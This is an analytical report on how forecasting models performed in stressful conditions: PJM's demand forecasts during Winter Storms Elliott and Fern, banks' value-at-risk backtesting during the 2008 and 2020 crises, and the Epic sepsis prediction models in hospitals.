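Winter Storm Elliott reached PJM's territory on Friday 23 December 2022, at the start of the Christmas weekend. PJM's forecasts for Friday and Saturday were about 8% below the actual peaks, according to a PJM summary reprinted by PA Environment Daily (2023). At 5:45 a.m. on Friday, PJM's forecast for 8 a.m. on Saturday was 119,745 MW, which was 8.62% too low, according to Sotkiewicz's presentation on PJM's performance. This implies that PJM underestimated demand by about 11,300 MW.

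PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) describes how staff made the forecasts. They started with a weighted average of forecasts from a group of models trained on three years of data, then adjusted it for known biases, taking extra care around holidays. On Thursday, they raised Friday's forecast peak from 124,600 to 127,000 MW, which was still far too low.

On Friday, demand was below forecast while staff were preparing Saturday's forecast. They reasonably concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would continue to do so on Saturday, but demand rose steeply when the cold arrived.

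Three years of training data also gave the models few useful examples. The earlier cold days that PJM now uses for comparison were in 2014, 2015 and January 2019, so a model trained on the three years before Elliott would have had none of them in its data, let alone one on a holiday weekend. PJM also considered whether a switch to electric heating had changed how demand responds to cold, but found no sign of a change in its territory large enough to explain the forecast error.

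PJM's earlier results had given no warning of its forecast errors during Winter Storm Elliott. Between 1 and 23 December 2022, its error for the daily peak in demand exceeded its 3% target on only one day, according to *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power markets, carried out the inquiry with NERC, which sets reliability standards. The inquiry found that most of the operators at the centre of the storm had significantly underestimated peak demand.

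The forecast error alone wouldn't have caused an emergency, because PJM had scheduled more generation than its forecast and reserve rules required. But by 8 a.m. on Saturday, breakdowns and fuel shortages had made about 46,000 MW unavailable, nearly a quarter of PJM's generating capacity and four times the forecast error. PJM asked customers with special contracts to reduce their use. It first estimated the reduction at 7,400 MW but later found it was about 3,500 MW.

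PJM got through the morning without cutting off any customers, partly by reducing exports that its neighbours had been counting on. Duke Energy Carolinas lost imports from PJM and cut off up to 1,000 MW of demand. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which also lost imports, cut up to 10% of its load. In all, operators in the southeast cut off more than 5,400 MW at various times, the largest deliberate cut on record in the eastern grid. An error in one operator's forecast can therefore harm customers in another operator's territory, and comparing PJM's forecast with its own demand wouldn't reveal that harm.

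PJM preliminarily estimated that generators faced up to $2 billion in penalties for failing to deliver power they had been paid to have ready, according to Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm*. The penalties therefore don't measure the cost of the forecast error.

### Comparing the two errors

Fern's surplus mostly cost money, while Elliott's shortfall helped bring the eastern grid close to instability. On 27 January 2026, PJM's hourly forecasts were off by 4.59% on average, or about 140,000 megawatt-hours over the day. By a rough calculation, each surplus megawatt-hour would have cost about $1,500 even if forecast error had caused all of that day's $203 million in uplift.

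The best available figure for the cost of power cuts comes from Winter Storm Uri in Texas in 2021. FERC cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimate that the storm cost the state's economy $80 billion to $130 billion. Cutting off 20,000 MW for four full days would leave 1.92 million megawatt-hours undelivered, probably more than Texas lost. Dividing $80 billion by that amount gives about $42,000 per megawatt-hour, or 28 times the cost of the surplus.

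Both numbers are rough. The losses in Texas include damage that the cold would have done anyway, and much of Fern's uplift had other causes. But even if the ratio were several times smaller, it would still justify planning for more than the expected demand. That doesn't justify inflating the forecast itself. An operator that does so and then adds reserves for forecast error pays for the same protection twice, and can't tell how much protection it has.

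FERC's inquiry recommends that operators consider a wider range of outcomes several days ahead, covering demand, plant failures, fuel, transmission and the needs of neighbouring grids. Short-term plans usually start from single values and adjust for the loss of one or two plants. During Winter Storm Elliott, the same cold raised demand, froze equipment and reduced gas supplies at the same time. Separate forecast intervals for each quantity would not have given operators the probability that demand is high while many plants are out. They need a joint forecast for that.

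### When habits change

The unusual conditions during Winter Storms Fern and Elliott lasted for days, but the lockdowns of spring 2020 changed the relationship between weather and demand for weeks or months, because offices and schools stayed closed whatever the temperature.

How fast a forecast recovers from such a change depends on how much weight it gives to recent data. Suppose demand drops by 15% overnight, and an operator's model learns normal demand from the last three years, weighting every week equally. After four weeks of lockdown, 4 of the 156 weeks in its data reflect the new level, so retraining the model corrects about 0.4 percentage points of the 15-point error. Subtracting last week's average error from each new forecast would correct nearly all of the error after one week.

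The foundation models that Simeone tested on Texas demand were closer to the second case. They received the previous three weeks of demand with each forecast, so three weeks into the lockdown, all of their input came from it. Their low errors are averages over the whole lockdown, though, and don't show how large the errors were in the first days, when most of the input predated it.

However, adapting quickly to recent errors can make a forecast worse. On 23 December, the first day of Elliott, PJM's staff saw that demand was below the forecast and assumed it would stay low, much as a model that corrects for its latest errors would. That assumption would have improved the forecast during a lockdown, but here it made the next day's forecast worse. Forecasters need to know why demand is low, because they can't tell a lasting change in habits from a quiet morning before a cold front using demand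 data alone.

Closures during Fern caused the same problem on a smaller scale. PJM lowered its forecast for 30 January by 6,300 MW between 27 January and the evening of 29 January, which removed most of the error. Staff or models may have learned from the previous days' low demand, but the weather forecast may also have improved, and PJM doesn't separate the two effects.

### Errors inherited from the weather forecast

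PJM buys hourly weather forecasts for 28 stations from three companies and averages them, giving more weight to the companies that have recently been more accurate. Averaging reduces errors that differ between the companies but not errors they share. During Fern, the combined temperature forecast was too cold all week, even when made only one day ahead.

PJM doesn't name the companies in its reviews or say whether they used conventional weather models, AI models or both. Conventional models calculate how the atmosphere will change from equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Most AI weather models learn these changes from decades of past weather, and they need much less computing power to run. But they may be less reliable when temperatures break records, because a record temperature is outside the range of their training data for that place, whereas the equations in conventional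 models still apply.

Asch and colleagues found some support for this worry: the uncertainty ranges of AI weather models covered extremes poorly, although conformal correction fixed this. The correction makes the stated uncertainty more accurate, but it can leave the central forecast just as wrong, and PJM relied on a single number in its plans for 27 January.

To choose between the two kinds of weather model, an operator would need to know how often their warnings of extreme cold are false, as well as how they perform on record-breaking days. Scoring them only on those days would be useful for a storm like Elliott, but it could mislead an operator preparing for one like Fern. A model that always predicted extreme cold would do well on such a test, and it would have made PJM's forecast for 27 January even worse, because PJM was already preparing for record demand that never came.

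### Which models were behind the forecasts

The records contain little about the demand models. PJM's 2023 briefing lists four neural networks among its eight models, but its report on Elliott describes the models only as a suite trained on past data, and its review of Fern doesn't describe them at all. Neither the report nor the review gives each model's forecast error, so readers can't tell whether the neural networks did better or worse than the methods that look for similar past days, or how much the staff's adjustments added to the error.

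TVA was more open about the model it used to prepare for the winter of 2022–23. The model used 24 regressions, one for each hour, to relate demand to temperature and the calendar over the previous three years. Anyone could read and question its assumption that the most extreme cold would come in January, but Elliott came in December. TVA used this model for seasonal planning, not for its forecasts during the storm, but it shows that a model can be easy to understand and still rest on a wrong assumption.

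The same is true of the errors that PJM could explain. A regression with three coefficients would also have forecast too much demand on 27 January if it had been given a temperature 6°F too low and no information about closures. These storms are evidence that forecasters fail when conditions change or an important input is missing or wrong, but not that opacity made the failures worse. Opacity might have done so if, for example, staff had trouble seeing which model was overestimating the effect of the cold, but PJM doesn't report any such difficulty.

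Operators can also protect themselves from a model's errors without knowing how it works. Itron says its software forecasts about 65% of peak demand across nine North American grid operators, so a fault in it could affect many of them at once. In the days before Elliott, ERCOT discovered an anomaly, according to S&P Global. Itron denied that its software was at fault and said ERCOT relied on other forecasts during the storm because it hadn't had time to thoroughly test new features, including improvements for extreme weather.

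## How banks' market-risk forecasts have performed in crises

Banks that use their own market-risk models must compare their forecasts with outcomes every trading day, and the results affect how much capital they have to hold. These daily comparisons make their record more systematic than grid operators' storm reviews, although supervisors keep much of it confidential.

### Two ways to calculate VaR

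At the close of trading, a bank knows its positions and has to forecast how much they could lose by the next close. Historical simulation uses past market moves to make this forecast, without an equation for how markets behave. The bank applies each of the last 250 trading days' market moves separately to its current positions and sorts the 250 results. One percent of 250 is 2.5, so the 1% VaR lies between the second- and third-largest losses. In this example, the bank uses the third-largest.

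If a bank has $1 billion invested in the S&P 500 after a calm year in which the three worst daily falls were 2.1%, 1.9% and 1.8%, the third-largest loss sets its VaR at $18 million. If the index then falls by 5% in a day, the third-largest loss becomes 1.9%, and VaR rises only to $19 million. A second 5% fall raises it to $21 million. It jumps to $50 million only after a third such fall, and stays there for most of a year even if markets calm down within a week.

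Volatility models react faster. The usual one, GARCH(1,1), updates its forecast of the variance σ² after each day's return *r*:

σ²(*t* + 1) = ω + α · *r*²(*t*) + β · σ²(*t*).

If returns follow a normal distribution, the 1% VaR is 2.33 times σ. Using data up to 6 March 2020, Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021) estimated α at 0.286 and β at 0.587 in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*. With those values and a usual volatility of 1% a day, one 5% fall raises the volatility forecast to 2.8%. The next day's VaR on the same $1 billion rises from $23 million to $65 million.

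But GARCH's VaR estimate is also low at the start of a crisis, because data from a calm period contain little information about how bad a crisis will be. If volatility doubles before the estimate adjusts, normally distributed losses exceed the 1% VaR on about 12% of days.

### What a year of backtesting can detect

An exception is a day when a bank's loss exceeds its VaR. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has supervisors count a bank's exceptions over 250 trading days. Zero to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. Under the US rule in force in 2020, a bank in the green zone multiplied the sum of its VaR and its stressed VaR, which it calculated from a past crisis, by 3.00. The multiplier rose to 3.40 at five exceptions and 4.00 at ten.

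If exceptions are independent and the model is correct, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions is

P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) · 0.01^*k* · 0.99^(250 − *k*),

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The probability of none is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. Adding the probabilities of zero to four gives 89.2%, so a correct model has five or more exceptions about 11% of the time. Replacing 0.01 with 0.02 describes a model whose losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should. The table uses probabilities from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

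| True exception rate | Green zone (0–4) | Amber zone (5–9) | Red zone (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should still lands in the green zone 44% of the time. The committee's statement that accepting green-zone models leaves only a small chance of accepting an inaccurate one is therefore wrong for such a model, though it holds for one with five times as many exceptions as it should have. The committee uses three zones because, as it acknowledges elsewhere, no single cut-off makes it rare both to accept an inaccurate model and to reject an accurate one.

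A correct model produces only two or three exceptions a year, which makes it hard to test on one year of data. Four years of data would make the test much more reliable. With 1,000 days and a cut-off of 16 exceptions, supervisors would wrongly reject a correct model about 5% of the time and wrongly accept the 2% model about 15% of the time. But the bank's positions, the markets and probably the model itself would change over four years, so the test would no longer be about one forecaster.

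The zones also do not detect excessive caution. If losses exceed a model's VaR on one day in a thousand, the model has no exceptions in 78% of years. Banks have a reason to overestimate VaR because underestimating it brings penalties. According to Abboud and colleagues, O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) found that banks' VaR figures were too conservative both before and after the 2008 crisis.

### Exceptions on consecutive days

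The binomial calculation treats exceptions as independent, and the count ignores when they occur. Five exceptions in one week put a bank in the same zone as five scattered over a year, but they are much more dangerous because the losses add up before the bank can raise capital or sell assets.

A standard test, developed by the econometrician Peter Christoffersen, checks whether an exception is more likely on the day after another exception. It compares the fit of a model with a single exception rate for all days with that of a model with one rate for days that follow an exception and another for days that don't. If the exceptions fall in random order, twice the difference in log-likelihood should be below 3.84 in about 95% of cases. This statistic is 0.2 for five exceptions that are well spread out and 31 for five on consecutive days.

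Even one pair of consecutive exceptions is informative, since a correct model produces one in only about 2.5% of years. But this form of the test misses clusters with gaps, such as an exception every other day. *Evaluating Banks’ Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) used regulatory data from individual trading desks and found that exceptions in the previous ten business days predicted further exceptions, as did the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility. Past exceptions became more predictive during the COVID-19 crisis. An accurate VaR should already account for both predictors, so these models omitted information that was available to their users.

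### The crises of 2008 and 2020

During 2007–2009, the S&P 500 fell by 6% or more on about one trading day in a hundred, or seven or eight days. Each of those days would have cost the $1 billion portfolio above at least $60 million, more than three times the VaR from a calm year. Abboud and colleagues note that trading volume fell sharply in that crisis and banks suffered significant trading losses. US rules later added stressed VaR to the capital calculation, and until 2020 banks nearly always based the stressed figure on data from 2008.

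In the first quarter of 2020, nine systemically important US banks had 57 exceptions (days when losses exceeded the bank's value-at-risk forecast), an average of 6.3 each. A correct model would average 0.6 over the quarter's 62 trading days. Losses on the days with exceptions totaled $6.3 billion, or about $110 million per exception. Credit positions contributed to 50 of the 57 exceptions and interest-rate positions to 32.

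Abboud and colleagues ran standard VaR models on three market indices and an equal mix of them to test whether better models would have helped. The table gives the exceptions in the same quarter.

| Model | S&P 500 | Treasury bonds | Corporate bonds | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 8 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Historical simulation, data a week old | 10 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| GARCH, parameters updated daily | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
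| GARCH, parameters from 2019 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| GARCH, parameters from 2019, data a week old | 8 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

Fresh data mattered at least as much as the choice of model. On the equal mix, GARCH was the best model with current inputs and the worst with old ones. Updating the parameters every two weeks worked as well as updating them daily. Under most of the models, the mix also had more exceptions than any of its parts, plausibly because government bonds did not offset falls in shares as they usually do.

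Abboud and colleagues conclude that extraordinary markets, not material deficiencies in the models, mainly caused the exceptions. The comparison suggests that a bank couldn't easily have switched to a much better standard model, but it doesn't show that the banks' models were accurate. A correct model would have six or more exceptions in 62 days less than once in 20,000 quarters, so the best benchmark failed too. The banks' habit of setting VaR high may also have improved their average, making their models look better than they were.

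The paper's evidence that markets were more volatile in early 2020 than in 2008 is weaker than it looks. It compares the worst day of early 2020 with the 1st or 99th percentile of daily moves in 2007–2009, not with the worst day of that period. For the S&P 500, this gives a one-day fall of 12% in 2020 and 6% in the earlier crisis, but the index fell by more than 6% on several days in 2007–2009.

A bank could also have exceptions without losing money overall, because the backtest uses hypothetical profit and loss, which assumes that the bank keeps yesterday's positions unchanged and earns no fees. In March 2020, gains on new positions more than covered the losses on old ones at the largest banks. That is reassuring about their solvency, but the VaR forecasts, which cover only the old positions, were still too low.

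### How regulators adjusted the multipliers

Suppose a bank has a VaR of $100 million and a stressed VaR of $200 million. At a multiplier of 3, it must hold $900 million of capital. If higher volatility doubles VaR, the requirement rises to $1.2 billion. If the bank also records ten exceptions during the turbulence, the multiplier rises to 4 and the requirement to $1.6 billion. The bank has to find the extra capital just after losing money, when selling assets is hardest.

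US regulators let banks keep their multipliers at the 31 December 2019 level until 30 September 2020. Without this relief, market-risk capital would have been about $3.3 billion higher. Regulators then excluded every exception from 6 to 27 March 2020 but kept those outside that window, most of which came from month-end revaluations or risks particular to one bank.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) kept the higher multiplier but let firms subtract the resulting increase from the capital they held for risks their VaR models left out, according to its *Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020). For example, if crisis exceptions raised a firm's VaR-based requirement from 1,000 to 1,333, it could cut its requirement for those other risks from 400 to 67, leaving the total unchanged. The European Central Bank temporarily lowered a different multiplier, which supervisors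 set to compensate for models that may understate risk, according to its announcement quoted in a forum post, *Current event ECB temporarily allows lower capital requirements for market risk*.

Without the relief, banks facing higher requirements might have stopped lending and trading, which would have deepened the downturn. But the 16 trading days that US regulators excluded from the backtest were among the few that tested whether VaR works in a crisis. Without them, a model can pass based on its performance in ordinary markets, so a pass gives supervisors little reason to rely on the model in the next crash.

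### Expected shortfall and the delayed rules

VaR also doesn't measure the size of losses beyond it. Two portfolios can both have a 1% VaR of $10 million even if losses above that level average $12 million in one and $60 million in the other. Expected shortfall is that average, so it differs between the two portfolios.

The revised Basel rules, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, base capital requirements on expected shortfall. Abboud and colleagues explain that banks will calculate it only for stressed conditions, so requirements should rise less when markets become volatile. This reduces the need to forecast a crisis, since banks should already hold the capital. But whether that capital is enough depends heavily on how closely the next crisis resembles the stressed period in the data.

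Supervisors will still test the models by counting VaR exceptions, with multipliers from 1.5 to 2. A trading desk with too many exceptions can lose permission to use its model and have to switch to the standardised approach, in which regulators set the formula. The rules also let supervisors make allowances in a crisis, as they did in 2020.

The agreed date for implementing the revised market-risk standards was 1 January 2023, but by October 2025 they were in effect in only about 40% of the 27 member jurisdictions, according to the Basel Committee.

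The United States had not finished its version by early December 2026. In March, the Federal Reserve (2026) proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall and adding a standardised approach as a fallback, but it set no implementation deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026). The Fed's vice chair for supervision expected a final vote by the end of December (Schroeder, 2026).

In the UK, most of the new regime starts on 1 January 2027, but HM Treasury gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the rules on internal market-risk models. Firms keep their existing model permissions until then. The PRA was consulting on changes to the new model rules, including a longer monitoring period for one of the tests, according to MLex's *UK prudential watchdog sets out plans for market risk internal model approach* (2026).

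In June 2026 the European Commission adopted temporary changes to the market-risk capital rules, to run for three years from January 2027 unless the European Parliament or member governments objected. Under the changes, the rules apply in adjusted form, with a multiplier that offsets increases in capital, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* less precisely calls this a delay. Bautzer (2026) reported in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that the relief had done little to encourage the use of internal models. If banks choose the standardised approach instead, fewer capital requirements will depend on a bank's own forecasts, whatever model produces them.

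### Tests of neural networks and foundation models

Researchers have begun to try foundation models on the same problem. *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting* compares TimesFM with GARCH, with quantiles taken directly from past returns, and with a generalised autoregressive score (GAS) model. GAS resembles GARCH but derives its updates from the assumed distribution of returns, so a version with a fat-tailed distribution reacts less to a single extreme day. According to the paper, risk managers' research still relied largely on econometric methods of this kind.

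In the March 2020 results, updating GARCH's parameters cut exceptions on the equal mix from nine to six. A neural network that beats GARCH with old parameters may therefore do so only because those parameters are out of date. The fair baseline is a GARCH model that receives new data and re-estimates its parameters as often as a bank could. A foundation model used zero-shot can adapt only through the recent returns in its input.

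Unlike Chronos-2, many foundation models forecast no quantile below 10%, so someone has to extrapolate to get the 1% VaR. If the 10% quantile is a loss of $10 million, the 1% VaR is $18 million for a normal distribution and $24 million for a common fat-tailed one (Student's *t* with four degrees of freedom). That difference comes entirely from the choice of distribution, which is made outside the network. Expected shortfall requires even more information about the tail. No loss function can train a model to forecast expected shortfall alone, as the pinball loss does for a quantile, but developers can train a model to forecast it together with VaR.

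Testing on many stocks gives less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. If losses on 100 stocks all exceed their VaR on the day of a crash, the test records 100 exceptions, but they all come from the same event. Tests of foundation models may also be affected by the indirect leakage that Meyer and colleagues demonstrated with stock indices.

Whatever its score, a GARCH model has the advantage that its parameters can help explain its errors. When Abboud and colleagues re-estimated theirs after the crash, α, the weight on the latest squared return, had risen from 0.286 to 0.394. They could therefore conclude that the old model had underestimated the effect of sudden volatility. With the other parameters unchanged, the new α would have raised VaR after a 5% fall by about 15%. The standard errors, 0.069 and 0.105, are too large to establish how much α really changed. Still, supervisors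 can examine and dispute such an explanation, and the parameters of TimesFM don't offer a comparable one.

This advantage helps with diagnosis after the event. Historical simulation is even easier to understand than GARCH, but it did worse in the crash when both used current data and parameters.

### When forecasts move prices

Market prices can respond to a risk forecast, unlike the weather in a demand forecast. Suppose ten firms each hold $430 million of the same shares and each have a VaR limit of $10 million. At a volatility of 1% a day, they are exactly at the limit. The shares then fall 3%, and the GARCH model above raises its volatility forecast to 1.8%. To get back under the limit, each firm has to sell about $180 million of shares, or $1.8 billion in total.

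The effect of these sales depends on how much they lower the price. If each $1 billion sold lowers it by 1%, the shares fall another 1.8%, volatility forecasts ease slightly, and the selling stops. If each $1 billion lowers it by 2%, the shares fall another 3.6%, forecast volatility rises to 2.4%, and the firms have to sell a further $0.5 billion. The original 3% fall has then grown to more than 7% without any new information about the companies. Each firm has followed a sensible rule, and different models would cause the same problem if they reacted to the same fall at the same time.

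Capital rules can add to this pressure, because exceptions at many banks in the same weeks raise their multipliers at the same time. Regulators cited this kind of retreat from trading as a reason for the relief in 2020. However, the data that Abboud and colleagues present don't show a general retreat. Transactions at the largest US banks increased in March 2020, whereas trading had dried up in 2008.

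That is limited evidence against feedback. Trading volume also counts forced sales, so high volume doesn't show whether banks were cutting their risk overall. The figures don't cover hedge funds and other investors with similar limits, and because regulators held the multipliers down, nobody observed how banks would have traded under higher ones. The pandemic also lowered prices and raised VaR at the same time, so their moving together isn't evidence that one caused the other. Measuring the feedback would require records of which sales firms made because of risk limits and how far those sales moved prices.

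Acting on a forecast can also distort a backtest by changing the outcome. When many firms sell because their models forecast high volatility, the selling can cause that volatility and make the forecast look right. The opposite happens when a grid operator prevents a predicted overload, which makes a good forecast look wrong.

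## How hospital early-warning models have performed in use

Banks run daily backtests, but hospitals often install early-warning models without first testing them on their own patients, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Most public evidence on how these models perform therefore comes from researchers at hospitals that use them, who can compare the alerts with patient records.

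Among hospital early-warning models, the Epic Sepsis Model has the fullest record of performance in use. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, and patients treated earlier are less likely to die, so a few hours' warning could be valuable.

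### Version 1 at the University of Michigan

The first version was a logistic regression. It added up weighted inputs from the patient's record and converted the total into a score from 0 to 100, which it updated several times an hour. Epic's own tests gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The AUROC here is the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a random patient who doesn't.

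In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%). These included 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, so the model missed 67% of cases. Only 12% of the flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

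Even that overstates how much the alerts could have helped, because most of the 843 patients had received antibiotics in time anyway. The model flagged only 183 patients whose antibiotics were late, which is 7% of the sepsis cases and one in 38 of the hospitalizations with an alert.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened.

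Results elsewhere were also poor. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that the model detected 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments in Texas, with a median warning time of zero minutes. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a later meta-analysis of Epic's prediction tools found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the underlying studies had tested its first-generation models.

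### How doctors' orders give away the answer

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders a blood culture, a lactate test and antibiotics. At 2:20 p.m. the model recalculates the patient's score. Antibiotics are among its inputs, so the score rises above the alert threshold. At 4 p.m. the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the alert with those criteria will count a correct prediction with 100 minutes' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the alert.

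The orders were already in the record at 2:20 p.m., so using them does not involve information from the future, unlike the leakage in benchmarks. But they reflect the judgement of the person the alert is supposed to inform.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers then scored version 1 on three sets of predictions.

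| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all the hospitalizations, so alerts for randomly chosen patients would have been correct about as often as the alerts in the last row.

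Leakage doesn't explain the whole fall, because predictions made earlier in a stay also have less data behind them. The typical record of a patient with sepsis contained 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders among its inputs. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If predicting earlier lowered both models' scores equally, it accounts for nine of the 15 points that Epic's model lost, and the model's dependence on orders accounts for the other six.

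The scoring method may also have lowered the last figure. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score in the period. A patient with sepsis might have only a few hours of scores before the first order, whereas the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours, which gives many more chances of a high score. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), a study of intensive-care data, also describes how longer stays produce higher peak scores by chance alone. The Michigan results are good evidence that version 1 rarely gave doctors new information, but they don't establish that its early scores were worse than guessing.

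### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on data from their own past patients. Its developers also stopped using billing codes to define sepsis and adopted the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of a suspected infection together with worsening organ function. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

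Wong, Currey and colleagues studied version 2 across 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model to their own data. To compare the sites, the researchers chose a threshold for each one at which the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases in advance.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
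| Threshold that flags 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| High scores per true warning, next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

At every site, version 2 did better than version 1 on the same patients. Its AUROC also stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Version 2 therefore seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions, which is its most important improvement over version 1.

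The differences between sites still matter to a hospital about to install the model. A score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, so one hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at finding infections patients arrive with than those they develop in hospital. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, where patients also tended to have more complex illnesses.

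The 60% figure excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour and had no blood count available, because version 2 can't produce reliable scores in that hour without one. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. No model could have given much warning for patients who arrived with sepsis, but counting the excluded cases lowers the share the model flagged to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

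Testing a model while staff act on its alerts can also make the alerts look more accurate than they are. The study counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if a clinician orders a culture and gives at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, and if the patient's organ function has also worsened, the patient counts as a sepsis case and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they found that sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after the switch to version 2, which suggests that the effect was small. The study also doesn't count patients whose sepsis nobody treated, so its results don't show whether the model would have found them.

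### Why good models still raise many false alarms

Take a model that flags 80% of patients who will develop sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of the others alone (its specificity). Among 10,000 patients with a sepsis rate of 5%, 500 develop sepsis and the model flags 400 of them. It also flags 950 of the other 9,500. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, is

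400 / (400 + 950) = 30%.

If only 0.5% of patients develop sepsis, the same model flags 40 of the 50 cases and 995 of the 9,950 other patients, so its positive predictive value is 40/1,035, or about 4%. Its AUROC would be the same, because it distinguishes patients who develop sepsis from those who don't as well as before. For half its alerts to be correct at this lower rate, without missing more cases, it would need a specificity of 99.6%.

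When ward staff want to know whether a patient will develop sepsis soon, they are trying to predict a rarer event than sepsis at any time. Between 2% and 7% of patients in the four health systems had sepsis at some point. But the sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value that Wong and colleagues report for a four-hour horizon imply that only about one prediction in 400 came within the four hours before onset. Because such cases were so rare, the positive predictive value at this horizon was only 2% to 4%, even at sites with an AUROC of 0.86.

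Based on the four-hour figures, a nurse who took five minutes to check each high score would spend nearly six hours per correct warning at Michigan and two at Emory. Hospitals can avoid much of this work by silencing repeated alerts. When Wong and colleagues simulated silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours, the number of alerts fell substantially, but most of those remaining were still false.

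Staff may stop responding under such a load. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The commentary also wrongly presents the AUROC of 0.87 from Michigan as the share of high-risk patients identified. That share was 79% at the hospital's threshold, even with the late predictions included.

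### Counting patients or counting predictions

Suppose 100 patients each spend 24 hours in hospital and get a new score every hour, and five of them develop sepsis at the end of that time. The model gives four of the five a high score throughout the last eight hours. It also gives ten patients without sepsis a high score all day. Counted by patient, four of the 14 with high scores develop sepsis, or 29%. If each hourly score is instead counted as a separate prediction, the same 14 patients have 272 high scores, of which 32, or 12%, come in the eight hours before sepsis.

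Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 both per hospitalization and per prediction in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The data covered 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals, where the model ran without local tuning and staff did not see its scores. The AUROC was 0.86 per hospitalization and 0.62 per prediction. The positive predictive value was 14.5% per hospitalization and about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

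For the first calculation, Tuttle and colleagues took each sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. Ward staff could not identify those eight hours in advance, because they would need to know when sepsis will begin. The method also ignores false alerts that sepsis patients had earlier in their stay.

An AUROC based on each patient's highest score also depends partly on how long patients stay. Short stays can make a model look better than it is, and half the patients without sepsis left within five hours, so they had little time to produce a false alert. Kamran and colleagues' inpatients stayed for days, so using the highest score may have lowered the AUROC.

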